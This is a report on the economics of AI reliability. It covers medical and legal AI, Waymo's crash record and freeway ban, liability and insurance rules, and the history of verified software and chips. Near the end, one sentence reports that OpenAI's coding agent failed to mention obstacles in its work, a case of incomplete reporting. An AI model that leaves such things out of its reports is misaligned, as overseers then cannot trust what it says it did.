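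Companies that sell AI to hospitals can reduce errors without changing the underlying model. They can have the model look up the hospital's guidelines before answering, block doses above a limit, or send doubtful cases to a doctor. Other users of the model gain nothing from this. The general model improves only if its developer also works on medicine, as OpenAI appears to do. It runs its own medical test, HealthBench, and can use the results to improve the model it sells to everyone.

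Legal research tools also rely on retrieval. Because courts publish their decisions, a program can look up whether a cited case exists, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument. If the lawyer doesn't check, the client may lose the case and the court may punish the lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By September 2025, a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin listed more than 200 court decisions involving invented legal material, according to Foley & Lardner. These penalties give lawyers a reason to buy tools that check citations, but the developer loses money only if lawyers switch to a rival.

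Law firms pay far more to check an AI's work than to use the model. With GPT-6.2 Astra, reading a 100,000-token contract and writing a 5,000-token memo costs about $1. If a lawyer then spends an hour checking the memo at $400 an hour, the checking costs 400 times as much as the AI. A model that safely cut the checking to half an hour would be worth $200 more per memo.

Law firms could thus fund a lot of reliability research, but much of their money currently goes to people who compensate for the models' unreliability. Legal work does have some influence on general models, because Artificial Analysis' test on Harvey's legal tasks gives developers a public score to compete on, whether or not law firms are a large share of their customers.

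### Driverless cars

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project, now Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Its investors therefore waited 11 years for a public driverless service, whereas a chatbot company could have released its product in the first year with a warning about mistakes.

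Fares have paid for very little of Waymo's work on reliability. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $284 million at the end of 2025, or about $12 per paid ride. Weeks later, the company raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion (*Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). The amount raised equals 56 years of revenue at the 2025 rate. EVMagz puts the total raised since Waymo separated from Google's project at about $27 billion. Much of that money pays for cars and expansion into new cities, so the total overstates spending on reliability, but it also leaves out what Google spent before the separation.

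Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Waymo, was to supply $13 billion of Waymo's latest $16 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, an error-tolerant business where showing someone the wrong ad costs almost nothing. It had profits to invest and expected driverless cars to repay them. This isn't spillover, because selling ads didn't make the cars any safer. An AI developer that expected a similar return could use chatbot revenue to fund work on making medical AI reliable.

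Most of the financial return on making a self-driving car reliable comes from doing without a driver. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, or one fewer per million five-mile rides. If such a crash costs $1 million, the extra safety is worth $1 a ride. A driver who earns $25 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $12.50 a ride. A hospital that could stop checking notes would gain in the same way. In both cases, the seller earns most from making a person unnecessary, which it can't do until the system is reliable enough to work alone.

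Waymo also has more reason than a chatbot developer to worry about each error, because it operates the cars itself and has no driver to share the blame for a crash.

Little of this reliability work is likely to improve a general language model. Data from car sensors and simulated collisions won't teach a chatbot about drug doses. Waymo's method of justifying each release may be more useful elsewhere. Waymo says it tests new software against a set of acceptance criteria, then assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. A company selling medical AI could do the same, but it would need an agreed way to decide whether an answer had caused harm.

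### The crash record and its limits

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
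| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

IIHS made an independent comparison using earlier data. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Waymo's cars were also 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, according to *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the report. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4%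 above in Austin, where the sample was small.

Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better, since a car with nobody in it has no passengers to hurt. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo with no occupant, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. The cars often drive empty between customers, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction. The airbag figure is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

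The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims in which its cars, over 25 million miles, led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles those drivers travel.

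Even 271 million miles are too few to reliably compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering the same distance would have had roughly three fatal crashes. Waymo's record also reflects the work of staff who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. It covers only one company because Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage.

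The most important limit of both comparisons is that they cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Waymo wasn't driving on freeways without a human during the IIHS study period.

California banned Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, 2026, after three of the company's cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had previously allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November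 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

That recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which in effect makes them abstain. Its safety record on city streets was little evidence of how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes, just as Kotte's statistical guarantees failed when the new cases didn't resemble the sample.

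These events also show how much pressure a regulator can apply before anyone gets hurt. Officials can act on near misses. On November 9, the federal road safety regulator also opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behavior around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but chatbot developers have no comparable duty to report each dangerous answer about a drug.

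### How a user's loss becomes a seller's cost

Waymo pays for many of its own errors, but a company that sells a model to a hospital may pay for none of them. What it pays, per use, is

**s × p × u × C**

where *p × u × C* is the expected loss from uncaught errors, as before, and *s* is the share of that loss that ends up with the seller. In the drug-dose example, the expected loss is $192 per question. Suppose one harmed patient in ten makes a claim and half of those claims succeed against the developer, for the full amount. Then *s* is 5% and the developer pays $9.60 per question, 480 times the 2 cents it earns from a 500-token answer.

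Halving the error rate would save the developer $4.80 a question, a far stronger incentive than the token price provides. But the developer has cheaper ways to avoid the cost. It can forbid medical use in its terms, make the hospital accept liability in the contract, or charge much more. Liability leads to research only if those options are unavailable or cost more than the research.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline refused to pay it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling moved the loss from the customer to the company that used the chatbot. It would have affected the chatbot's supplier only if Air Canada had recovered the money from the supplier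 or bought a better product.

The award itself creates little incentive. If only one misled customer in a hundred went to a tribunal and won, the airline would pay about C$8 per error. Legal fees and bad publicity probably cost it more. The case also predates most of today's technology, since the chatbot gave its answer before ChatGPT became popular (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025, *Beyond Accuracy*).

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold software sellers liable. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by defective medical software can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a lawsuit because of an invented citation.

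A seller who offers a warranty takes on the loss voluntarily. Imagine a legal AI company that promises $1,000 for each memo containing an invented citation and charges an extra $5 per memo. If 2% of its memos contain an invented citation, the warranty costs an average of $20 per memo and loses money. If 0.1% do, it costs $1 and makes a profit. A law firm can therefore infer something about the error rate from the offer without running thousands of tests, even when unreliable sellers make the same claims as reliable ones.

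Warranties work best when both sides can easily agree on what counts as an error. Anyone can look up a citation, but it might take years to settle whether a memo gave bad advice. A seller that expected such disputes would either refuse to cover them or charge a lot for the coverage.

An insurer that knows a product's error rate can reward reliability by charging less to cover a safer product, so the buyer saves on premiums and the seller can charge more. Driving suits this well because insurers have decades of data on accident claims. They have much less data on language models, and some have withdrawn coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose insurer adopts them has to bear the excluded losses itself. It may then demand a more reliable product or decide not to use AI.

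Other insurers have begun to cover AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. Such policies give sellers a reason to reduce errors only if the premium depends on the error rate, because with a flat premium careful sellers would help pay for the errors of careless ones.

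Regulators can act without a victim making a claim. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life and state it in the instructions. Providers that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies pay the lower of the two). These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm VdA, they are currently due to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices.

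The EU amendment that postponed the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. A delay of 16 months may not matter much to developers who plan as far ahead as the drug companies in Acemoglu and Linn's study. But developers who have seen one deadline move may expect the next to move too, which would weaken their incentive to make systems reliable before the law applies.

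The Act also leaves gaps. Its high-risk list includes AI that helps a court research the law but not the same tool in a law firm. Li and colleagues object to the emphasis on accuracy, arguing that people rely on a model less critically as it becomes more accurate. In the formula, *u* then rises as *p* falls. If halving the error rate from 2% to 1% made pharmacists so trusting that they missed 96% of the wrong doses instead of 48%, patients would be no safer. Such a large change seems unlikely, but a regulator that looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice it. A better rule would limit the errors that get past the human and the AI together.

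### Is demand too small, or is it waiting?

One explanation for the modest amount of reliability research in medicine and law is that customers in those fields would bring in too little revenue. If so, better incentives must come from outside the market, for example from liability or public money. The other explanation is that these customers would pay a great deal, but only for a product that no seller can yet offer. In that case, developers already have a large reward to aim for.

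Current sales can't distinguish between them, because a large market can stay hidden until the product is good enough. This is the adoption threshold in Gans's model. Waymo had almost no revenue from driverless rides before 2020. By Sacra's figures, its paid rides then rose to about 200,000 a week in early 2025, 450,000 in December 2025 and more than 500,000 by November 2026, though the growth partly reflects the number of cars and cities.

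Self-driving cars also disprove the claim that high-stakes revenue must be large before anyone will fund the research. Investors put up billions because of what they expected passengers to pay. However, their target was unusually clear. Human drivers provide a standard to beat, crashes are easy to count, and every city needs more or less the same product. A hospital needs AI for hundreds of different tasks, each with its own errors and its own standard. Investors might find each of those markets too small to justify the cost of proving reliability, even if together they were worth more than the taxi market.

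Buyers' statements are only weak evidence that they are waiting to buy more reliable AI. Foley & Lardner cites surveys in which financial companies rank accuracy among the main barriers to using AI, but a company can sincerely name accuracy as its main concern and still refuse to pay twice as much for a more accurate model. The legal market also gives some reason to doubt that buyers are waiting. Lawyers would benefit from a more reliable model, but some already use AI and check the output.

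Conditional contracts would give better evidence of demand, and buyers could sign them before anyone built the product. A group of hospitals could commit to paying a fixed price for any tool that an independent tester found to make fewer than one serious dosing error in 10,000 cases. If the commitments added up to far more than the likely cost of research and testing, there would be large unmet demand. If hospitals wouldn't sign, or would sign only at prices close to what they pay today, the market would probably be too small to cover that cost.

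Changes in state rules offer another way to test whether the need for supervision holds back demand for AI. When a state lets AI do a task without a doctor's approval, researchers can compare what patients and hospitals there spend on the AI with spending in states that still require approval. A jump in spending in the states that dropped the requirement would suggest that it had been holding demand back. If spending stayed flat even though the AI worked and insurers would cover it, that would count against this explanation.

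Buyers might also be waiting for proof that existing models are reliable, rather than for better models. To find out, a tester could run an existing medical model on 30,000 cases and give the results to half of a group of interested hospitals. If the model made no serious mistakes, that would be enough to confirm an error rate of at most one in 10,000. If the hospitals that saw this result then bought much more than the others, a lack of evidence would have been holding back demand. Paying for more tests would then help patients more, at least at first, than paying for more research.

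## How software reliability was paid for

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense tried to create a market for computers with proven security. It published a standard and set up a centre to evaluate products, but did not commit to buying them. Other industries paid for reliable software and chips through certification, regulated prices, recalls and ordinary sales. How much each spent on preventing failures depended largely on who bore the cost of a failure.

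### Proof for military computers

In the 1960s people began to share one computer through separate terminals, and the military needed to stop users cleared only for secret files from reading top-secret ones. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a panel that told the Air Force in 1972 that no existing system could do this, and that working around the problem wasted $100 million a year. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme. The Air Force had a clear reason to pay for it, because it bore the loss itself and knew the loss's estimated size.

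Experts broke into every system the military asked them to attack, including some whose makers had spent millions on repairs. Researchers therefore proposed putting everything that security depended on into one small program, called a security kernel, and proving that it obeyed a few rules. In the most influential set of rules, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, a program can't read anything above its clearance, and it can't write to a less secret file while it has a secret one open. The second rule stops a malicious program from copying secrets into a file that anyone can read. Bell and LaPadula showed that a system that starts out secure stays secure if every step obeys the rules, so nobody has to imagine every possible attack.

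Government agencies, including the National Security Agency, paid for much of this research. In *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, Clayton reviews MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* and describes it as an account of how program verification "came to promise so much and deliver so little".

Verifying code was slow. By one estimate from the period, trained specialists verified two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people had the training. At four lines a day, one person would have needed about 50 years to verify the almost 50,000 statements in the security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was developing for its VAX computers. Even the highest class, A1, of the Department of Defense's standard, known as the Orange Book, therefore required a proof that the design was secure but not that the code followed the design.

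Few customers wanted A1 systems. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 units of the first version of its A1 system and never broke even. When it considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that aiming for A1 instead of the class below would enlarge the market by 5% at best. DEC began planning its kernel in 1981 and started full customer trials in late 1989, then cancelled it because the manager responsible expected it to lose money. US export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to close allies.

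MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in the market for secure products. Proof and evaluation took years, so the products were expensive and out of date by the time they went on sale. Buyers chose cheaper and newer machines, which kept the market for secure ones small and their prices high. Government departments did the same, waiving the strong security they had asked for in their requests for bids.

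Error-tolerant customers contributed to this failure because their spending made ordinary computers improve so fast that a secure machine looked obsolete. Their spending did not take money away from research on proof. A medical AI model that took five years to certify would face the same problem if hospitals could buy a far more capable general model in the meantime. A firm commitment to buy secure machines, like the conditional contracts suggested earlier for hospitals, might have prevented the failure.

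### What a complete proof cost

The seL4 project later proved that the code itself was correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which has full control of the hardware, so that a single fault in it can do almost any damage. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the amount of work involved:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
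| --- | --- |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building general tools and libraries for proof | 9 |
| Proving this kernel correct | 11.5 |

The total comes to $362 per line of code, or about $3 million for a kernel of roughly 8,700 lines. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need only eight person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools now exist.

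Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a high-level security certificate that gives less assurance than seL4's proof. According to *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a post by a member of the team (microkerneldude, 2016), seL4 cost two to three times as much to build as Pistachio, a similar kernel with no guarantee. Proof could therefore save money for customers who had to have certified software, but not for those who would accept ordinary good engineering.

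The Australian government funded the organisation that did the work. A company would have found the work harder to justify, since the nine person-years spent on tools benefit anyone who verifies a kernel later, including its competitors. Proof also adds work to every change. A small optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify.

For decades, formal methods had a reputation for taking far too long and requiring a doctorate, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*. Yet they had reached some software that ordinary people use even before AI began writing proofs in bulk in 2026. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) lists verified encryption code in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. It also describes the program that controls access to data on Amazon's cloud service and answers more than a billion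 requests a second. These programs are mostly small, and a fault in any of them could harm a huge number of users, so proving them correct costs very little per user.

Advocates of software verification inside Amazon and Microsoft argued that proof would let engineers change critical code quickly without fear of breaking it. They had learned not to rely on the promise of fewer errors, because managers couldn't put a value on it. Amazon's verified program was also three times as fast as the one it replaced. Customers who already assumed the old program was safe got a guarantee they hadn't asked for, because it came with extra speed they would pay for. The economic models in this report leave out this kind of spillover.

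### Aircraft and telephones

An aircraft maker can't sell an airliner until regulators certify it. For software, American and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, which grades each program by the harm its failure could do. A program must meet 71 objectives if its failure could bring down the aircraft, 26 if its failure would be a minor nuisance to the crew, and none if it can't affect safety. One of the strictest objectives requires tests showing that, when a decision depends on several conditions, each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten conditions, this takes at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

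In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare reported that thorough testing made critical space software about four times as expensive as less rigorously tested code. An aircraft maker can still pass the cost of such testing on to airlines, because its rivals have to meet the same standard and can't undercut it by testing less.

The grading also keeps error-tolerant uses from affecting the others. An airliner's entertainment system and flight controls run on software of very different quality, and nobody expects the entertainment system to pay for the controls or set their standard. Keeping the two separate takes work, however. MacKenzie and Pottinger mention that on some Boeing 777s the entertainment units at each seat were physically connected to flight-critical computers, so the developers had to make sure that passengers couldn't interfere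 with those computers.

Some aviation companies go beyond testing. Airbus used a tool called Astrée to confirm that the main flight control software of the A340 and A380 had no run-time errors, according to Booz Allen's *The math that makes technology trustworthy*. The UK's air traffic controllers use iFACTS, a system of 250,000 lines of code that the National Academies describe as possibly the largest formally proven system ever developed. Its programmers used a restricted language without features that would have made proof difficult, and a computer could then check more than 150,000 facts about the code in about three hours.

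Certification doesn't make software safe if the specification is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor, which was largely what Boeing had designed it to do.

Until 1984 AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and regulators set its prices to cover its costs plus a return on the capital it invested. If they allowed a return of 8%, a $1 million backup system would earn the company $80,000 a year on top of its cost. AT&T therefore had little reason to economise on reliability and some reason to overspend. It designed its first electronic switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or about three minutes a year.

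People who would have put up with an occasional dead line helped pay, through their bills, for the reliability that hospitals and fire stations needed, so they strengthened the incentive to provide it instead of diluting it. No AI developer has captive customers it could charge in this way.

Much of the engineering went into recovering from faults instead of preventing them. Hoare describes programs called software audits, which search a system's tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values. These audits lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. The resets sometimes lost data. Nobody noticed this in a telephone exchange, but it would be unacceptable in air traffic control. Recovery can also cause failures. In January 1990 a flaw in AT&T's recovery software made its long-distance switches crash one another for about nine hours, blocking tens of millions of calls.

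### The Pentium's division fault

In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly, because a lookup table in the chip lacked a few entries. Intel (1994) put the rate at one reduced-precision result in nine billion divisions of random numbers. At that rate, someone who did 1,000 such divisions a day would get an error about once every 25,000 years. But people don't divide random numbers, and some do millions of divisions a day. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated that a heavy spreadsheet user might get an error every 24 days.

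At first Intel replaced the flawed chip only for customers who could show that they needed a correct one. After weeks of criticism, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge. Hoare observes that in every industry, error rates drop dramatically when the cost of errors moves from the customer back to whoever caused them. In this case, public anger led Intel to take on that cost without intervention by a court or regulator.

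Most of the angry customers would never have encountered the fault. In its 1994 annual report, Intel attributed the episode partly to computers having become a consumer product, whose buyers expected more than earlier computer users had. Buyers can therefore care more about reliability than their expected losses suggest, at least when the fault is easy to describe and gets into the news. A chatbot's false statement rarely has the same effect, because people already expect some, and no single one shows that the product is defective.

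Intel then made much more use of formal verification. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes how the company verified the Pentium 4's division unit, the part that had failed in the earlier chip. By the Core i7, Intel was using proof rather than testing as the main check on the part of the processor that carries out calculations (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*).

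According to *Chips with Confidence*, a history of formal verification at Intel, the company and an industry research consortium funded university work on these methods from 1990 to 1994, before anyone found the fault. The fault's $475 million cost gave Intel a reason to use what researchers had already developed. IBM and AMD adopted similar methods, so proof became ordinary commercial practice in chip design.

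Chips are unusually well suited to being proved correct, because a published standard defines the correct result of every division and a company can't easily repair a chip after selling it. The second reason has since weakened. When Intel confirmed another flaw in 1997, it expected to fix it with a software update and replace no chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997).

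### Why software makers sell first and fix later

Software makers could always repair their products after sale, and the internet made such repairs very cheap. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs the same for a thousand copies as for a million, so the vendor has an incentive to release a buggier program early and patch it once the market has grown.

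An example with invented figures shows how strong this incentive can be. A new program has 1,000 bugs. Each month of testing removes half of those that remain but delays the release, which costs the vendor $5 million in profit. A bug that survives until release does users $500,000 of harm and costs the vendor 5% of that amount through lost sales. Fixing it after release costs $1 million if the vendor has to replace copies, but only $20,000 if it can send a patch. The vendor keeps testing as long as the bugs it would remove in the next month would cost it more than the delay.

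| Situation | Cost counted per bug | Months of testing | Bugs at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor must replace copies | $1,025,000 | 7 | 8 |
| Vendor can send patches | $45,000 | 3 | 125 |
| Patches, and buyers pay less for a buggy program | $520,000 | 6 | 16 |
| Patches, best for vendor and users together | $520,000 | 5 | 31 |

With patches, the vendor tests for three months instead of seven and leaves about 16 times as many bugs. In the third row, buyers know how buggy the program is and reduce what they will pay by the full harm the bugs cause, so the vendor tests for six months. The last row also includes an assumed loss to users of $10 million in benefits for each month of delay.

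With informed buyers, then, the vendor tests for slightly too long. Arora and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a monopolist, which releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is probably because users gain from early access and the monopolist can't charge for all of that gain. An earlier version of the paper (Arora and colleagues, 2003) adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and makes up for it by spending more on patches.

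Early release is therefore not always bad for customers. It becomes a problem when buyers can't judge reliability, as in the second row, because the vendor then ignores most of the harm. A 2002 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that this harm was large. It estimated that inadequate software testing cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, with users bearing more than half, and that feasible improvements could save $22.2 billion. The researchers extrapolated from surveys of a few industries, so the totals are rough, but the users' share of the losses fits the second row.

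### Microsoft's change of policy and Google's error budgets

In 2001 a program called Code Red exploited a fault in Microsoft's web server software and infected 300,000 computers in 14 hours. The National Academies recount that customers complained loudly after this and a similar attack. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted. The Windows team stopped other work for two months to look for vulnerabilities, then spent about nine more months on repairs before releasing Windows Server 2003. In 2004 Microsoft began requiring security reviews and automatic code checks for its main products, and other large vendors soon copied the process.

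Mass-market revenue paid for Microsoft's work on reliability, and many of the customers who supplied it had little at stake if the software failed. Microsoft acted once faults threatened its reputation with everyone, including businesses that might have bought from a competitor. The work did not guarantee reliability. Attackers still find vulnerabilities in Windows, and Microsoft still releases patches.

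Google was more explicit about how much reliability is enough. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book its engineers published in 2016, rejects perfect reliability as a goal for almost any service. Each service instead has a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. For a service that gets a billion requests a month, the budget is a million failures. The team can release new features while some of the budget is left. Once it runs out, releases stop until the service is reliable enough again.

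The book gives a simple calculation for setting the target. If a service earns $1 million, raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900 in revenue, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less. A user whose phone connection fails 1% of the time wouldn't notice the difference. Google has deliberately shut down one internal service when it had been more reliable than promised, so that other teams wouldn't come to depend on the extra reliability.

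Google accepts this dilution deliberately, since it bases the reliability target on what typical users notice and what the service earns. But it also avoids dilution internally by selling its teams different levels of service. Teams that can tolerate delays use a version of its database that may cost as little as a tenth as much as the fast one, and other teams pay for better service.

An AI developer could use error budgets for outages as they are. Applying them to hallucinations would be harder, because a server records a false answer as a success. *Patching the Cloud* extends the work on patching to software that the vendor runs on its own computers. It starts from the observation that such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. AI developers mostly sell access to models that they run themselves. They bear the cost of a crash, but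 serving a hallucination costs them no more than serving a correct answer.

### Reliable without proof

Hoare, a leading developer of methods for proving programs correct, made the strongest case that ordinary commercial practice can make software reliable enough. In 1996 he asked why twenty years of predictions that large programs would fail because of their errors had turned out wrong. Delivered software still contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines, and of several thousand deaths that researchers could reliably attribute to dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors.

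Hoare attributes software's reliability to practices that other engineers would recognise. Experienced colleagues review a design before anyone writes code. Good companies treat a failed test as evidence about the people and methods that produced the code, and change those as well as the faulty line. Programmers also add redundant checks, which add little expense because hardware is cheap. According to the National Academies, Google later gave quick security reviews to teams that used a shared, well-checked library for controlling access to data, while teams that wrote their own faced extra reviews that could delay the product and the engineers' bonuses.

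Hoare argues that the errors that remain in software are numerous but almost harmless. People use even a very general program in highly stereotyped ways, so they soon run into the bugs on the usual paths, and programmers remove them. Suppose each remaining error would come up only once in 5,000 years, and users report 100 new ones a year. The program must then contain about half a million errors. Even if programmers fixed every one reported, removing a fifth of the total would take 1,000 years, so vendor and customer are both better off leaving them alone.

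Hoare did not conclude that theory had been useless, since programmers had adopted ideas from research on proof. One was types, which let a computer reject a program that tries to add a name to a number. Two decades after Hoare's paper, Cook noted that systems had grown far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

Types have since come closer to a guarantee. Languages such as Rust prevent a program from using memory it shouldn't access, the kind of error behind Code Red. The National Academies report that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system over six years as its developers moved to such languages. Google did not need to rewrite the old code, because programmers kept fixing errors there and stopped adding new ones. The guarantee covers only one kind of error, but it takes so little effort that programmers accept it for software of every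 kind.

### Where the cost fell

The cases differ less in how dangerous the software was than in whether somebody who could prevent failures had to pay for them.

| Case | Who bore the cost of failure | Who paid for reliability | What it cost | Did the methods reach ordinary software? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence and security | Mainly governments | Governments, through research funding | $362 a line for seL4 | Decades later, in small critical programs |
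| Aviation | Passengers, airlines and manufacturers | Manufacturers, who pass it on in prices | About four times as much as lighter testing, going by space software | Rarely |
| Telephones | Callers and the company | All subscribers, through regulated prices | Backup equipment throughout the network | Yes, especially automatic recovery |
| Chips | Users, then Intel | Intel, from sales | Not published, but the fault cost $475 million | In chip design, yes |
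| Mass-market software | Mostly users | Vendors, from sales | Nearly a year of work on one version of Windows | They began there |

Intel and Microsoft sold to huge numbers of casual users and still invested heavily in reliability once failures became expensive for them. Honeywell and DEC built products for the customers with the most at stake and lost money. The share of error-tolerant customers therefore explains little by itself. But sales of mass-market products did fund work to reduce errors and to guarantee narrow properties. Complete proofs mostly began with public money, and companies adopted them after earlier research had made them cheap or after an expensive failure.

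### How far the comparison with AI holds

All the proofs in these cases depended on a specification, which most questions put to a chatbot lack. The National Academies point out that formal methods do little to help even with old software if nobody can say completely what it should do. A specification can also omit something important. A program could obey the Bell–LaPadula rules by never writing to a forbidden file and still leak a secret one digit at a time, by keeping the processor busy or leaving it idle while another program measured the timing.

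Commercial developers who did not prove their programs correct relied on fixing faults one at a time. A programmer can find the faulty line, change it and rerun the old tests to see whether anything else broke. When a language model gives a wrong birthday, there is no single line to correct. Its developer can train it on the right answer, but the training may alter other answers, and the error may return when the question is worded differently. A developer can correct some errors outside the model, with a filter or an extra instruction, as OpenAI did when its coding agent failed to mention obstacles.

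Suppose that in the patching example each month of testing removes only 10% of the remaining faults instead of half, and everything else stays the same. The first month of testing would then save the vendor $4.5 million, less than the $5 million that the delay costs, so the vendor would release the program at once with all 1,000 faults. If buyers could judge reliability and paid accordingly, the vendor would test for 23 months. Buyers' ability to tell a reliable product from an unreliable one therefore matters even more when faults are hard to remove.

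Hoare's mosquito comparison may not apply to AI either. People ask a chatbot many different questions in their own words, so a large share of its errors may occur outside the most common uses. The comparison fits best when the use is narrow, as with a customer service agent that handles the same 50 requests all day. Its operator could find the common errors within weeks. Even then, the agent might fail at random on a request it had handled correctly a hundred times, whereas most software faults recur under the same conditions.

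Evaluation also struggles to keep up with new versions. Peter Neumann, who worked on one of the early military proofs, complained that by the time anyone had evaluated a system, the vendor was three or four versions ahead. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a statistical guarantee for one model doesn't apply to the next. Hoare noted that error rates in ordinary software also jump with each new version, but its makers can keep most of the old code and all of the old tests. AI developers can keep their tests too, but a good score is weaker evidence about untested cases than it is for ordinary software.

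The comparison works much better for the software around a model. A program that blocks excessive doses or checks that a cited case exists has a specification, and a programmer can fix its faults. The comparison also fits AI-written code, which is ordinary software that a programmer can test, patch or rewrite in Rust.

Memory-safe languages may be the most useful precedent for making the model itself reliable, because they removed a whole kind of error without anyone having to find each instance. Training a model to admit uncertainty is the nearest equivalent so far, and it is also cheap. But most of the factual answers Qwen3-8B gave after this training were still wrong, whereas safe Rust code rules out the memory errors it targets.
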